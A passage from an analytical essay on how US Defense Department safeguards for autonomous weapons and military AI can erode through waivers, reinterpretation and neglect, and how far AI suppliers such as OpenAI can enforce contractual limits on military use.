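Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because an adversary could use a list of weapons under review to plan its defenses. But the Department has also not published the number of waivers granted since 2012, which would reveal little about any weapon. No waiver under the directive is publicly known. This could mean that the Department has never needed one, or that it has kept its waivers secret.

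### The duty to tell Congress

Congress responded to this silence with two reporting duties. The first, section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, followed a period in which officials had been "tight-lipped" about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The enacted text, the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires a report to the defence committees by 31 December 2025 and then every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval, and must give the dates of the approvals and waivers.

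Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, since a yearly list could reach them many months later. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is likely to last. The requirement has no end date and covers any successor to the directive, so the rewrite ordered in June 2026 does not remove it. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the yearly reports.

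The reports and notices must be unclassified, but each may have a classified annex. The law does not require the Department to publish them, only to send them to the committees. Neither the first yearly report nor any waiver notice appears to have become public by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the Department delivered the report on time or has issued a waiver that would require notice.

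The two duties leave gaps. Thirty days is long enough for the military to use a weapon before the committees hear of the waiver. Exempt weapons appear in none of the four yearly lists, so Congress would not learn from them if officials interpreted the word "defending" too broadly. The duty in section 1061 applies to a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09. If the Barrier Removal Board set aside a testing rule using its authority from the January memorandum, the Department could argue that this was not a waiver under the directive and so required no notice.

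Still, the law makes routine waivers riskier, because a Deputy Secretary who signs one knows that members of Congress from both parties will read the reason. The law does not give suppliers the same information.

### What a waiver does to a contract

OpenAI's clause bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where" law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If an official waived such a requirement for one operation, the Department could argue that its policy includes the power to waive, so policy does not require human control in that case. OpenAI could reply that a waiver excuses people from following a requirement without abolishing it. The wording favours the Department, because "in any case where" means the test applies to each case separately, and a waiver is a decision about one case.

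Under the 2023 directive, this dispute might never arise. The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review but not the requirement for human judgment, so any protection OpenAI draws from that requirement would survive a waiver. The Deputy Secretary also cannot waive the testing requirements, which are the subject of the only sentence in OpenAI's contract that cites the directive by name. The Barrier Removal Board is a greater threat to that sentence, if its authority extends to the directive.

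This danger remains even if, as OpenAI maintains, the contract fixes laws and policies as they stood at signing. The January memorandum was already in force by then, so fixing all Department policy as of the end of February would preserve the board's waiver power along with the testing rules. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it said that the testing sentence refers only to the directive, as it stood on 25 January 2023, before the board existed.

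But a contract that cites the 2023 directive also includes paragraph 4.2, which allows senior review to be waived. Suppose a contract went further than any published one and barred the Department from using a model in an autonomous weapon unless the weapon had met "the senior review requirements of Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023)". If the Department abolished senior review in 2027, the contract would still require the old review because it cites the dated version. But in a crisis, the vice chairman could request a waiver under the old paragraph 4.2 and the Deputy Secretary could sign it. The Department would then have complied with the contract even though nobody had reviewed the weapon, because the 2023 requirements allowed the waiver.

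The date would still give the supplier some protection, because two senior officials would have to sign any waiver and claim an urgent military need. A supplier that wanted more could exclude paragraph 4.2 by number, or copy the requirement into the contract without its exception. The Department would have reason to refuse, since it would lose an emergency power that it keeps for every other weapon. It might more readily agree to notify the supplier of any waiver within 30 days, as it must notify Congress, at least where the supplier has staff cleared to receive the notice.

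Exemptions are harder than waivers to limit through contract wording. A contract that cited the 2023 version of the policy would keep that version's four exempt classes, and the Department could not weaken the supplier's safeguards by adding a fifth. But Department officials would still decide which class each new weapon belonged to.

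## New readings of old words, and rules that are not carried out

A safeguard can weaken without anyone revising the policy or signing a waiver. Officials may begin to interpret one of its terms more loosely, or the people who should carry it out may lose their posts, budget or instructions to do so. In both cases, a supplier who compared versions of the policy would find no difference.

### What officials say "human judgment" means

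The US government has long defended the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations called it deliberately vague, according to Just Security.

In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered a rewrite of the directive, a Department official described it much more firmly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

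The directive does not say this. It never uses the word "loop", and its senior review of autonomous weapons would have no purpose if a person always had to choose the target.

The official may have been describing practice, since there is no public report of the United States fielding an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. The official may also have used "in the loop" loosely, to mean that a person decides to launch the weapon. Elsewhere in the statement, the official promised a human in the loop only for "critical operational decisions" and did not list them.

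The statement could help OpenAI, whose contract bars its system from directing autonomous weapons only where a rule "requires human control". If the Department believes that the directive always puts a human in the loop, OpenAI can argue that the ban covers every autonomous weapon. But an unnamed official's remark to a news outlet is weak evidence of what a contract means, and another official could later interpret the directive differently. The Department must notify Congress when it changes the directive, but probably not when it reinterprets it.

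Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that his team had written the text to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law. A rule tied to the technology of 2023 would soon have needed replacing, but adaptable wording lets officials change what the rule requires without publishing anything.

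### When only doctrine makes a weapon semi-autonomous

Officials can also change which rules apply to a weapon by changing what they call it. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but "are fielded as semi-autonomous systems by doctrine and policy alone." A drone like Anduril's Altius could fall into any of the directive's three classes, depending on the procedure its users follow:

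| Procedure | Class under the directive | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone selects targets while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for certain defences against equipment |
| The drone selects targets with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes, except for certain non-lethal uses against equipment |

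The rules on testing and on designing for human judgment apply to all three, so the label mainly determines whether the weapon needs senior review.

A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it has a mode "intended to function" as an autonomous one, which limits abuse of the label. But it is unclear whose intention counts when a manufacturer has built a drone that can choose targets and the army's manual forbids troops to use that ability. If officials conclude that the manual settles the matter, the exemption rests on doctrine, which is customer policy. If the army later rewrote the manual to allow it, the directive would require senior approval for the new use, but the reviewers would be judging a weapon that the army had already bought and trained on.

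The human role can also shrink while a system keeps the same label. Suppose an operator controls four drones and spends 30 seconds checking each target they propose. The army then gives the operator 40 drones, which leaves three seconds for each target. The operator still selects every target, so the drones still count as semi-autonomous. A unit could also stretch the term "specific target group" from one formation of tanks to all the armoured vehicles in a valley, although the directive's examples suggest this goes too far.

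Outsiders may be unable to determine a weapon's class even after its use. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating troops without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

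### "Imminent" in the 2011 memo on targeted killing

Government lawyers can loosen even a word like "imminent", which has a much clearer ordinary meaning than "appropriate". A US Justice Department white paper dated 8 November 2011 set three conditions under which the government could lawfully kill an American citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force. An informed, high-level official had to determine that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the law of war.

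In ordinary English, an imminent attack is one about to happen. International lawyers often start from a nineteenth-century formula under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". The white paper instead used a "broader concept of imminence". Under this concept, the government did not need clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future. It could also consider whether it would get another opportunity to strike, and whether acting now would reduce the harm to civilians.

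The white paper went further for people with a record of planning attacks. If an official found that someone had "recently" taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there was no evidence that he had given them up, this supported the conclusion that he was still an imminent threat. The paper did not define "recently" or the activities. In practice, a lack of evidence that the person had stopped could replace evidence that he was about to attack.

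The Justice Department had a serious reason for this interpretation. Terrorist groups plan in secret and do not mass troops on a border, so a government that waits for the last moment may never recognise it. A strict test might forbid a strike on the only day one was possible. Still, in the lawyers' reading, "imminent" no longer had much to do with time, which is what the word normally describes.

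Obama's May 2013 guidance on strikes away from battlefields also used the word "imminent", requiring a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. The guidance covered many more people than the white paper did, and the government may not have given the word exactly the same meaning in both. But a supplier whose contract cited the guidance would have had good reason to ask what it meant, and the underlying legal advice was still secret.

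This case shows that legal review is a limited safeguard when the reviewers work for the official who wants to act. One case cannot show how often lawyers reinterpret words this way, and reinterpretations that stay secret never enter the record. "Appropriate" would be easier to stretch than "imminent" because it has no settled meaning.

### The responsible-AI guidance

The Department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in February 2020. A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary in May 2021 added six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. In 2022 a plan known as the Pathway turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort, such as building tools and appointing staff.

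On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how the Department applies this guidance. According to the study, the Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the military services, agencies and commands, known as components, carry it out. GAO surveyed 10 components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The components were the five main armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

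EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Subject | Answers for the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All 10 had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Project requirements | 4 said none of them matched the tenets |
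| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |

These answers suggest that the components found it easier to create a committee than to build the guidance into a project. But GAO looked at fewer than 3 per cent of the 378 AI projects that the Department had counted by February 2026, and the Department thought the true number was higher. GAO warned that its results do not describe the other projects. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not know how it will monitor the finished system. The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful than the four that found none.

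It is also debatable whether the four projects broke a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Department has signalled that staff should apply the tenets, but the tenets have less force than Directive 3000.09. A supplier that accepted "the Department's responsible-AI policies" as a safeguard might not realise how little those policies require.

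GAO's findings about the offices responsible for the guidance are more worrying, because they do not depend on the sample. The council that coordinates the work across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four components said they had problems in those months that collaboration could have helped with. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. In April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

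Some of the obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where the May 2026 agreements apply. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. The Department cannot fully assess a model if its maker withholds this information, so suppliers can contribute to the problem.

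Officials told GAO that the council had stopped meeting because of other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The Department had moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025, and officials did not expect to fill the vacant posts while it was being restructured. Hegseth gave a broader reason in a January 2026 speech, calling "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable.

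The Department agreed by email with both GAO recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that the Department had done neither by 22 October. Eight days was too little time to expect much, but the agreement to address staffing means less because the responsible officials have already said they are unlikely to hire anyone.

The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, and GAO conducted its survey before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so new leaders' dislike of the guidance can't fully explain the neglect. Rules also lapse because the people in charge of them are busy with other work.

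Hegseth's strategy then changed the term "Responsible AI", which had described the Department's own restraint, to also cover freedom from the supplier's restrictions. GAO writes that the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. If a contract promised only that the Department would follow its approach to Responsible AI, the Department could cite that promise as a reason to reject the supplier's limits.

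### The civilian-harm programme

The Department's rules on civilian harm had much firmer backing, including two statutes, but the Department still stopped carrying out much of the programme. On 25 August 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, it released an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan placed specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians live and what they depend on, challenge mistaken assumptions about targets, and assess reports of harm after a strike.

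Instruction 3000.17, issued on 21 December 2023, made these practices Department policy. Congress had required the Department to have such a policy. A separate statute requires it to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands.

Between October 2024 and September 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Department's internal watchdog, assessed all 133 actions. Its staff requested documents from every body responsible for an action, visited the centre and a special operations headquarters, and met nine outside organisations. They found in February 2025 that the Department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four. It had not fully implemented any by the deadline.

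Two senior officials had proposed major changes in February 2025. The acting under secretary for policy and the Secretary of the Army each gave Hegseth options to eliminate or greatly reduce the centre, and the Army also recommended cancelling the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision. The policy therefore remained in force, but much of the Department behaved as if he had cancelled it:

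- The steering committee, which had met seven times in two years, held no meetings after December 2024.
- The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open on 1 October 2025.
- One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.
- An official at another command did not want to commit resources to a programme that might soon change.

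A rule can fail without an order to ignore it. Once subordinates expect their leaders to drop a policy, they have little reason to spend money or staff on it. The leaders then never have to sign a revision that Congress or a supplier could object to.

The programme was already in difficulty before 2025. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024. But the later losses were much larger. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also began developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, written by a member of an advocacy group for civilians in conflict, puts staffing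 across the whole programme at 10 per cent of its original level.

*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said Hegseth saw the focus on civilian security as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". Early in 2025 he asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the civilian protection programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would make US strikes less efficient by increasing the risk of hitting the wrong target. These answers show that armed forces have their own reasons to keep restrictive rules, but the commanders' support did not save the programme.

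In a more formal defence to the inspector general, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the Department complied with one statute because it had appointed the required senior official, and with the other because the centre still had full-time staff. He added that the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that both were under review. His narrow reading of the law made a much smaller programme look lawful, but the inspector general rejected it because the first statute also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy, and the second gives the centre specific tasks.

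The Intercept (2026) reports that ten Democratic lawmakers, including Senator Warren, wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the Department unable to comply with the law. It also reports that Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Bryant has an obvious interest because the Department pushed him out, but two serving officials confirmed the staffing figures to The Intercept.

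The number of civilians who died as a result is harder to establish. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and reportedly resulted from outdated data. Keeping such data current was part of the programme's job, so the cuts may have contributed. But there is no public proof that a fully staffed programme would have caught the error, and US forces also killed many civilians before the cuts. The effect on later accountability is clearer. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank to one person, and in May Central Command's commander told senators that the command had not examined public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later, he said that he and his team had since examined them over a weekend.

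Rose and Allam report that by August 2026 the Department was considering partly restoring the programme. Neglect of a policy can be easier to reverse than a revision, because the policy is still formally in force. But rebuilding a trained staff takes longer than reissuing a document, and the original programme had needed more than two years to hire its people.

### The weapons-testing office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone independent of the military services buying a weapon would judge its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office evaluates whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have met the testing standard.

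In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. According to Liang, the next year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. But in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would give the office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against an adversary who adapts.

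The cuts did not abolish any test. The services run most tests, and some of the central office's work may have duplicated theirs. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to accept a weak result, and a smaller central office can question fewer of those results. The cuts may affect AI more than other weapons because software changes often and the directive requires further testing after changes.

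The published text of OpenAI's contract calls for "rigorous" testing but does not specify who must do it or who decides whether it was rigorous. The Department could satisfy that wording with a test that fewer independent experts had examined.

### What a supplier could notice

Outsiders did eventually learn of most of these changes, but often long afterwards:

| Change | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it |
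|---|---|---|
| Broader meaning of "imminent" | By November 2011 | A leak to NBC News in February 2013 |
| Responsible-AI council stops meeting | Late 2024 | GAO's report in October 2026 |
| Civilian-harm work stalls | Early 2025 | Press reports, then the inspector general's full account in May 2026 |
| Testing office loses half its staff | May 2025 | The Department's own announcement |
| A unit checks targets faster, or widens a target group | Unknown | Probably never, without a leak or an inquiry |

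The Department announced the cut to the testing office, and a supplier that follows the defence press would have known within days. A lapsed committee or an unfunded database is harder to spot, since neither requires an announcement. New interpretations are the hardest to spot, because they may exist only in legal advice or in an officer's habits. The supplier may be able to see some of the Department's use of its model, but that would not reveal how government lawyers interpret the rules.

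The under secretary's staff refused to let the inspector general's team observe a meeting of the civilian-harm steering committee or use the system that tracked the plan's progress, even though the inspector general has a legal mandate to examine the Department. A supplier has only the rights in its contract.

A dated reference to a policy offers little protection against reinterpretation, because officials can read the same words differently. The contract would offer more if it also recorded what the parties understood those words to mean. OpenAI could have asked the Department to confirm in writing that "human control" means that an operator approves each target. The Department might have refused, but OpenAI would then have known before signing that it could not rely on that reading of the clause.

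Tying a reference to a policy's text on a given date does not ensure that anyone carries out the policy. A bill before the U.S. Congress refers to the Responsible AI Pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later edits to the Pathway would not affect the bill. But the council was not meeting on that date, and almost half the work was still unfinished more than a year later. Instruction 3000.17 has also remained in force, so a reference to the current version and a reference to the December 2023 version would both have pointed to the same neglected rules.

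Citing an old version of a policy in a contract may even make neglect more likely, because once the Department replaces a policy, its staff have no reason to maintain the offices and databases that the earlier version relied on. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which led the Department's AI work when the tenets appeared in May 2021, closed the following year. A successor took over its duties, but a contract term citing the 2021 memorandum could not have guaranteed that.

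A clause would protect a supplier better if it required the Department to deliver something, such as a signed test report before it used a model in a weapon. If no report arrived, the supplier would know immediately that nobody had run the test, instead of having to wait for an auditor or a journalist to find out. The report might still be poor, and only staff with security clearances could read it.

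## Whether a government customer can be held to its promise

Suppose a contract requires the Department to test any autonomous weapon that uses the supplier's model to the standard of the January 2023 directive, even if the Department's policy later changes. (OpenAI believes its own clause does something like this, though the published wording leaves that in doubt.) If the Department dropped its testing rules in 2027 and sent such a weapon into combat untested, the supplier could claim that the United States had broken the contract, but it probably could not get a court to order the military to stop.

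### Ordinary contracts and other transactions

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract". She explains that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals that bind only the parties who signed them. A supplier's rights therefore depend a great deal on the type of deal.

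Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses on changes, termination and disputes. When an agency buys a commercial product under these rules, the seller's usual terms, including any acceptable use policy, are the starting point. An agency that wants broader rights needs the seller's agreement and often has to pay more. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time.

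The Department uses *other transactions*, which are agreements outside that rulebook, for research, prototypes and some production. The prototype contracts that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI received in 2025 were other transactions. These agreements have few default terms, so a supplier must negotiate any limit on use and any procedure for enforcing it.

| Matter | Ordinary commercial contract | Other transaction |
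|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | The supplier's usual terms, plus standard federal clauses | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Changing the terms | Both sides must agree in writing | As the agreement provides |
| Ending the deal without fault | The government may do so for its own convenience | As the agreement provides |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure | The Act does not apply, though the parties can copy its procedure |
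| Work during a dispute | The supplier normally has to continue | As the agreement provides |

Contracts for goods or services made specially for the government usually let officials order some changes without the supplier's consent, for example to specifications or delivery, provided the changes stay within the contract's general scope and the price is adjusted. A supplier selling on commercial terms can refuse any change, including the removal of a limit on use.

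The government can get round a refusal more easily through *termination for convenience*, which lets it end a contract it no longer wants even if the supplier has performed perfectly. It pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the rest of the contract, which a private buyer would normally owe. A supplier that insists on its clause can therefore lose the contract. The Department could no longer use that supplier's model in an untested weapon, but it could buy a competitor's.

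Sometimes the supplier has no contract with the government. Tillipman notes that Claude reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir. The developer's agreement is then with the intermediary, and its limits bind the military only if the intermediary has passed them on in its own contract with the government. A subcontractor generally can't sue the government for breach, so the developer's claim would be against the intermediary.

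### Why the usual remedy is money

A supplier with an ordinary contract first sends its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency accused of the breach. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier can go to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims. The supplier normally has to keep providing the product in the meantime. The process takes months or years, and Tillipman describes it as reactive rather than preventive.

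The remedy is usually money because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In the Tucker Act, Congress consented to claims for damages when the government breaks a contract, but judges have generally refused to treat this as consent to orders forcing an agency to perform the contract. A supplier can't easily avoid this limit by suing in another federal court under administrative law, because judges there look at whether the claim really depends on the contract. As a partial exception, a supplier may use the ordinary disputes procedure to ask for a ruling on what a contract term means. A ruling that the testing clause still applied would embarrass the Department and might change its behaviour, but it would not force the Department to stop using the weapon.

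Damages are also a poor remedy when this sort of promise is broken. They compensate the supplier for its own financial loss, and a supplier that was paid on time may have lost nothing a court can measure. They don't compensate the soldiers and civilians near an untested weapon, who are most at risk from it. The parties could set a sum in advance for each breach, but courts won't enforce a sum that works as a penalty, and the Department has little reason to agree to such a term.

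A contractual promise still gives the supplier its own legal claim. Tillipman gives the example of OpenAI, which generally could not sue over surveillance that violated someone else's Fourth Amendment rights but could treat that surveillance as a breach of its agreement.

OpenAI has not published the conditions on its right to terminate after a breach, such as how much notice it must give and whether the government gets a chance to fix the breach. By the time OpenAI used that right, the forbidden use would already have happened. Termination may also not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

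### Can the government bind its future self?

*United States v. Winstar* (1996), the leading case, gives the Department only limited support for an argument it might make, that a contract cannot take away its power to change policy.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones, which owed more than they owned. The regulators promised that buyers could count this gap as an asset, called "supervisory goodwill", towards the capital they had to hold. Congress largely abolished this treatment in 1989. Three institutions that had relied on it sued the government. Regulators had seized two of them after they fell short of the new capital requirements.

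Seven of the nine justices held that the government was liable for breach of contract. Congress was free to change the law, and the institutions had to obey the new rules, but the government owed them damages because it had promised to keep treating them under the old ones. For a supplier, that liability matters at least as much as the power to legislate, which Howard and Versweyveld emphasize when they use the case to argue that contracts cannot freeze the law.

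The government had raised two defences that the Department would probably raise again. One was the *unmistakability doctrine*, under which a court will not find that the government has given up a sovereign power unless the contract says so unmistakably. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, thought the doctrine did not apply to a promise to bear the cost of a change in the law, because a government that pays damages can still change the law. Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues accepted that governments do not ordinarily promise to limit their own powers, but found that the government in this case had made a clear enough promise.

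The *sovereign acts doctrine* protects the government when a "public and general" act, such as a wartime embargo, interferes with its own contract. The doctrine treats the government like a private party, which would not be at fault if a new law stopped it from performing. In *Conner Bros. v. Geren* (2008), the Army shut a builder out of a site on one of its bases for several weeks after the September 2001 attacks. A federal appeals court refused to compensate the builder for the delay because the Army had not aimed the closure at the contract. In *Winstar*, by contrast, Souter's opinion denied the defence partly because the 1989 statute had substantially the effect of releasing the government from its own promises.

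Howard and Versweyveld think this doctrine could defeat even an explicit freezing clause, since the court in *Conner Bros.* called it inherent in every government contract. Their view seems too pessimistic about clauses tied to policy. If a new directive stopped requiring tests, the Department could still run them and keep its promise. The defence would be stronger if Congress ordered the Department to field a weapon at once, or if an emergency closed the test ranges.

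The unmistakability doctrine is the more serious obstacle. Government lawyers would argue that a promise about how to fight a war curtails one of the most basic sovereign powers, and judges would reject that argument only if the contract's wording were very plain. A supplier would therefore do better with a contract that leaves the Department free to change its policy but makes it a breach to use the model in a weapon that has not passed the 2023 tests. This resembles the promise in *Winstar*, where the government could change the rule but had to pay for doing so.

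Even a clear victory can take years to produce any money. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions, ended up with about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after the statute and eight years after the Supreme Court's ruling.

### When an agency must follow its own rules

A supplier, or somebody harmed by a weapon, might try to enforce the directive itself instead of a contract. The *Accardi* principle, named after a 1954 Supreme Court case, requires an agency to obey its own regulations while they are in force. Joseph Accardi was an immigrant facing deportation, and the Attorney General's regulations required an appeals board to use its own judgement on whether to suspend it. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had influenced the result by circulating a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, which included Accardi. The Court held that, if this was true, Accardi should get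 a new hearing.

The Attorney General could have rewritten the regulations to take the decision himself, but he could not ignore them while they were in force. The principle therefore offers some protection against neglect and quiet evasion, but none against open revision.

Courts are also less willing to hold an agency to its internal rules. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman lost benefits because a social security official did not follow the agency's claims manual. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force and did not bind the agency. Courts may also excuse departures from procedural rules that an agency adopted for its own convenience, unless the departure seriously harmed the person complaining.

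Courts have applied *Accardi* to the armed forces, mostly when a service broke its own regulations on matters such as a soldier's discharge. They are far more reluctant to supervise weapons and operations. After National Guard troops shot students at Kent State University in 1970, students asked the courts to oversee the Guard's training and weapons. The Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), leaving such decisions to the elected branches. The main statute for challenging agency decisions also excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime.

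Most of these distinctions count against enforcing Directive 3000.09 in court. It assigns tasks to officials within the Department, did not go through public comment and concerns weapons rather than the rights of particular people. A plaintiff would also need to show that the missing review or test harmed it personally, and it is hard to see how a supplier could do so without relying on its contract.

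### Why officials bind themselves

Officials nevertheless write many rules that no court would enforce. In *Agency Self-Regulation* (2009), the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill examined why agencies limit their own discretion when no law requires it. An agency head may want to control subordinates or reassure outsiders whose cooperation the agency needs. A rule can also prevent stricter control by Congress or the courts, and it may help a policy outlast the people who wrote it.

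How long a rule lasts probably depends on which of these purposes it serves. Leaders who adopt a rule to control subordinates have no reason to bind themselves, which fits a directive that the Deputy Secretary can partly waive. A rule that reassures outsiders is more likely to last, but only while the agency needs those outsiders. The Department needed AI companies in 2026, but it had less need to reassure any particular one once several had accepted "any lawful use" or terms close to it.

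Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also legal scholars, consider the president's position in *The Credible Executive* (2007). Voters and legislators cannot easily tell whether a president wants power for good or bad reasons, so they may refuse even a well-motivated president powers he needs. He can earn their trust by taking steps that a badly motivated president would find too burdensome, such as appointing people from the other party, opening his decisions to scrutiny or publicly committing to limits. He may be legally free to break such a commitment, but doing so damages his reputation.

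On this account, a limit on military AI could hold even if no judge enforces it. Public reaction led OpenAI and the Department to add surveillance terms within days, which is some evidence for this. But a breach can damage a government's reputation only if people find out about it, and many of the waivers and reinterpretations described earlier were secret or hard to see. The administration must also care about appearing restrained. Hegseth presented the removal of suppliers' limits as an achievement, so relaxing another limit might lose him little support among the people whose backing he wants.

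### Promises to freeze the law for investors

Governments have made much more explicit promises to foreign investors. A company that spends billions on an oil field cannot move the wells if the host country changes the law, so it may ask for a freezing clause, also called a *stabilisation clause*. Two arbitrations over oil concessions show how differently tribunals can treat these clauses.

Libya had promised two American companies, Texaco's overseas subsidiary and California Asiatic, that changes to its petroleum law would not affect their contractual rights without their consent. It nationalised their concessions in 1973 and 1974. René-Jean Dupuy, the sole arbitrator, ruled in 1977 that a state can use its sovereignty to make such a binding promise, and that Libya had broken it. He ordered Libya to restore the companies' rights rather than just pay damages. Libya, which had refused to take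 part in the arbitration, never gave the concessions back and settled by supplying the companies with $152 million worth of crude oil.

Kuwait made a similar promise to the American company Aminoil in 1948, in a 60-year concession, which it ended in 1977. A tribunal decided in 1982 that the clause did not rule out nationalisation. It accepted that a state could promise not to nationalise, but thought the commitment so serious that the contract would have to state it expressly, and probably limit it to a fairly short period. The clause still protected Aminoil against confiscation without compensation. The tribunal awarded the company about $180 million, including interest and an allowance for inflation.

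The reasoning in *Aminoil* resembles the unmistakability doctrine, and an AI supplier could satisfy it more easily than an oil company because a two-year promise to run specified tests is narrow and short. Such a promise also avoids a common objection to stabilisation clauses, that they stop a state from improving protection for workers or the environment. A clause that preserved the 2023 tests would prevent the Department from loosening them but could leave it free to add stricter ones.

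But the oil companies had advantages that a military supplier usually lacks. They could go to arbitrators outside the host state's courts and try to collect an award from the state's property abroad. Their losses were also financial, so oil or cash could largely make up for them. Freezing clauses are so unusual in American procurement that the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall seeing one.

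### Secrecy and the people outside the contract

A supplier cannot enforce a promise if it never learns of the breach. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The company could not see the Department's prompts, directly observe how the Department used Claude, or enforce its own policy by technical means.

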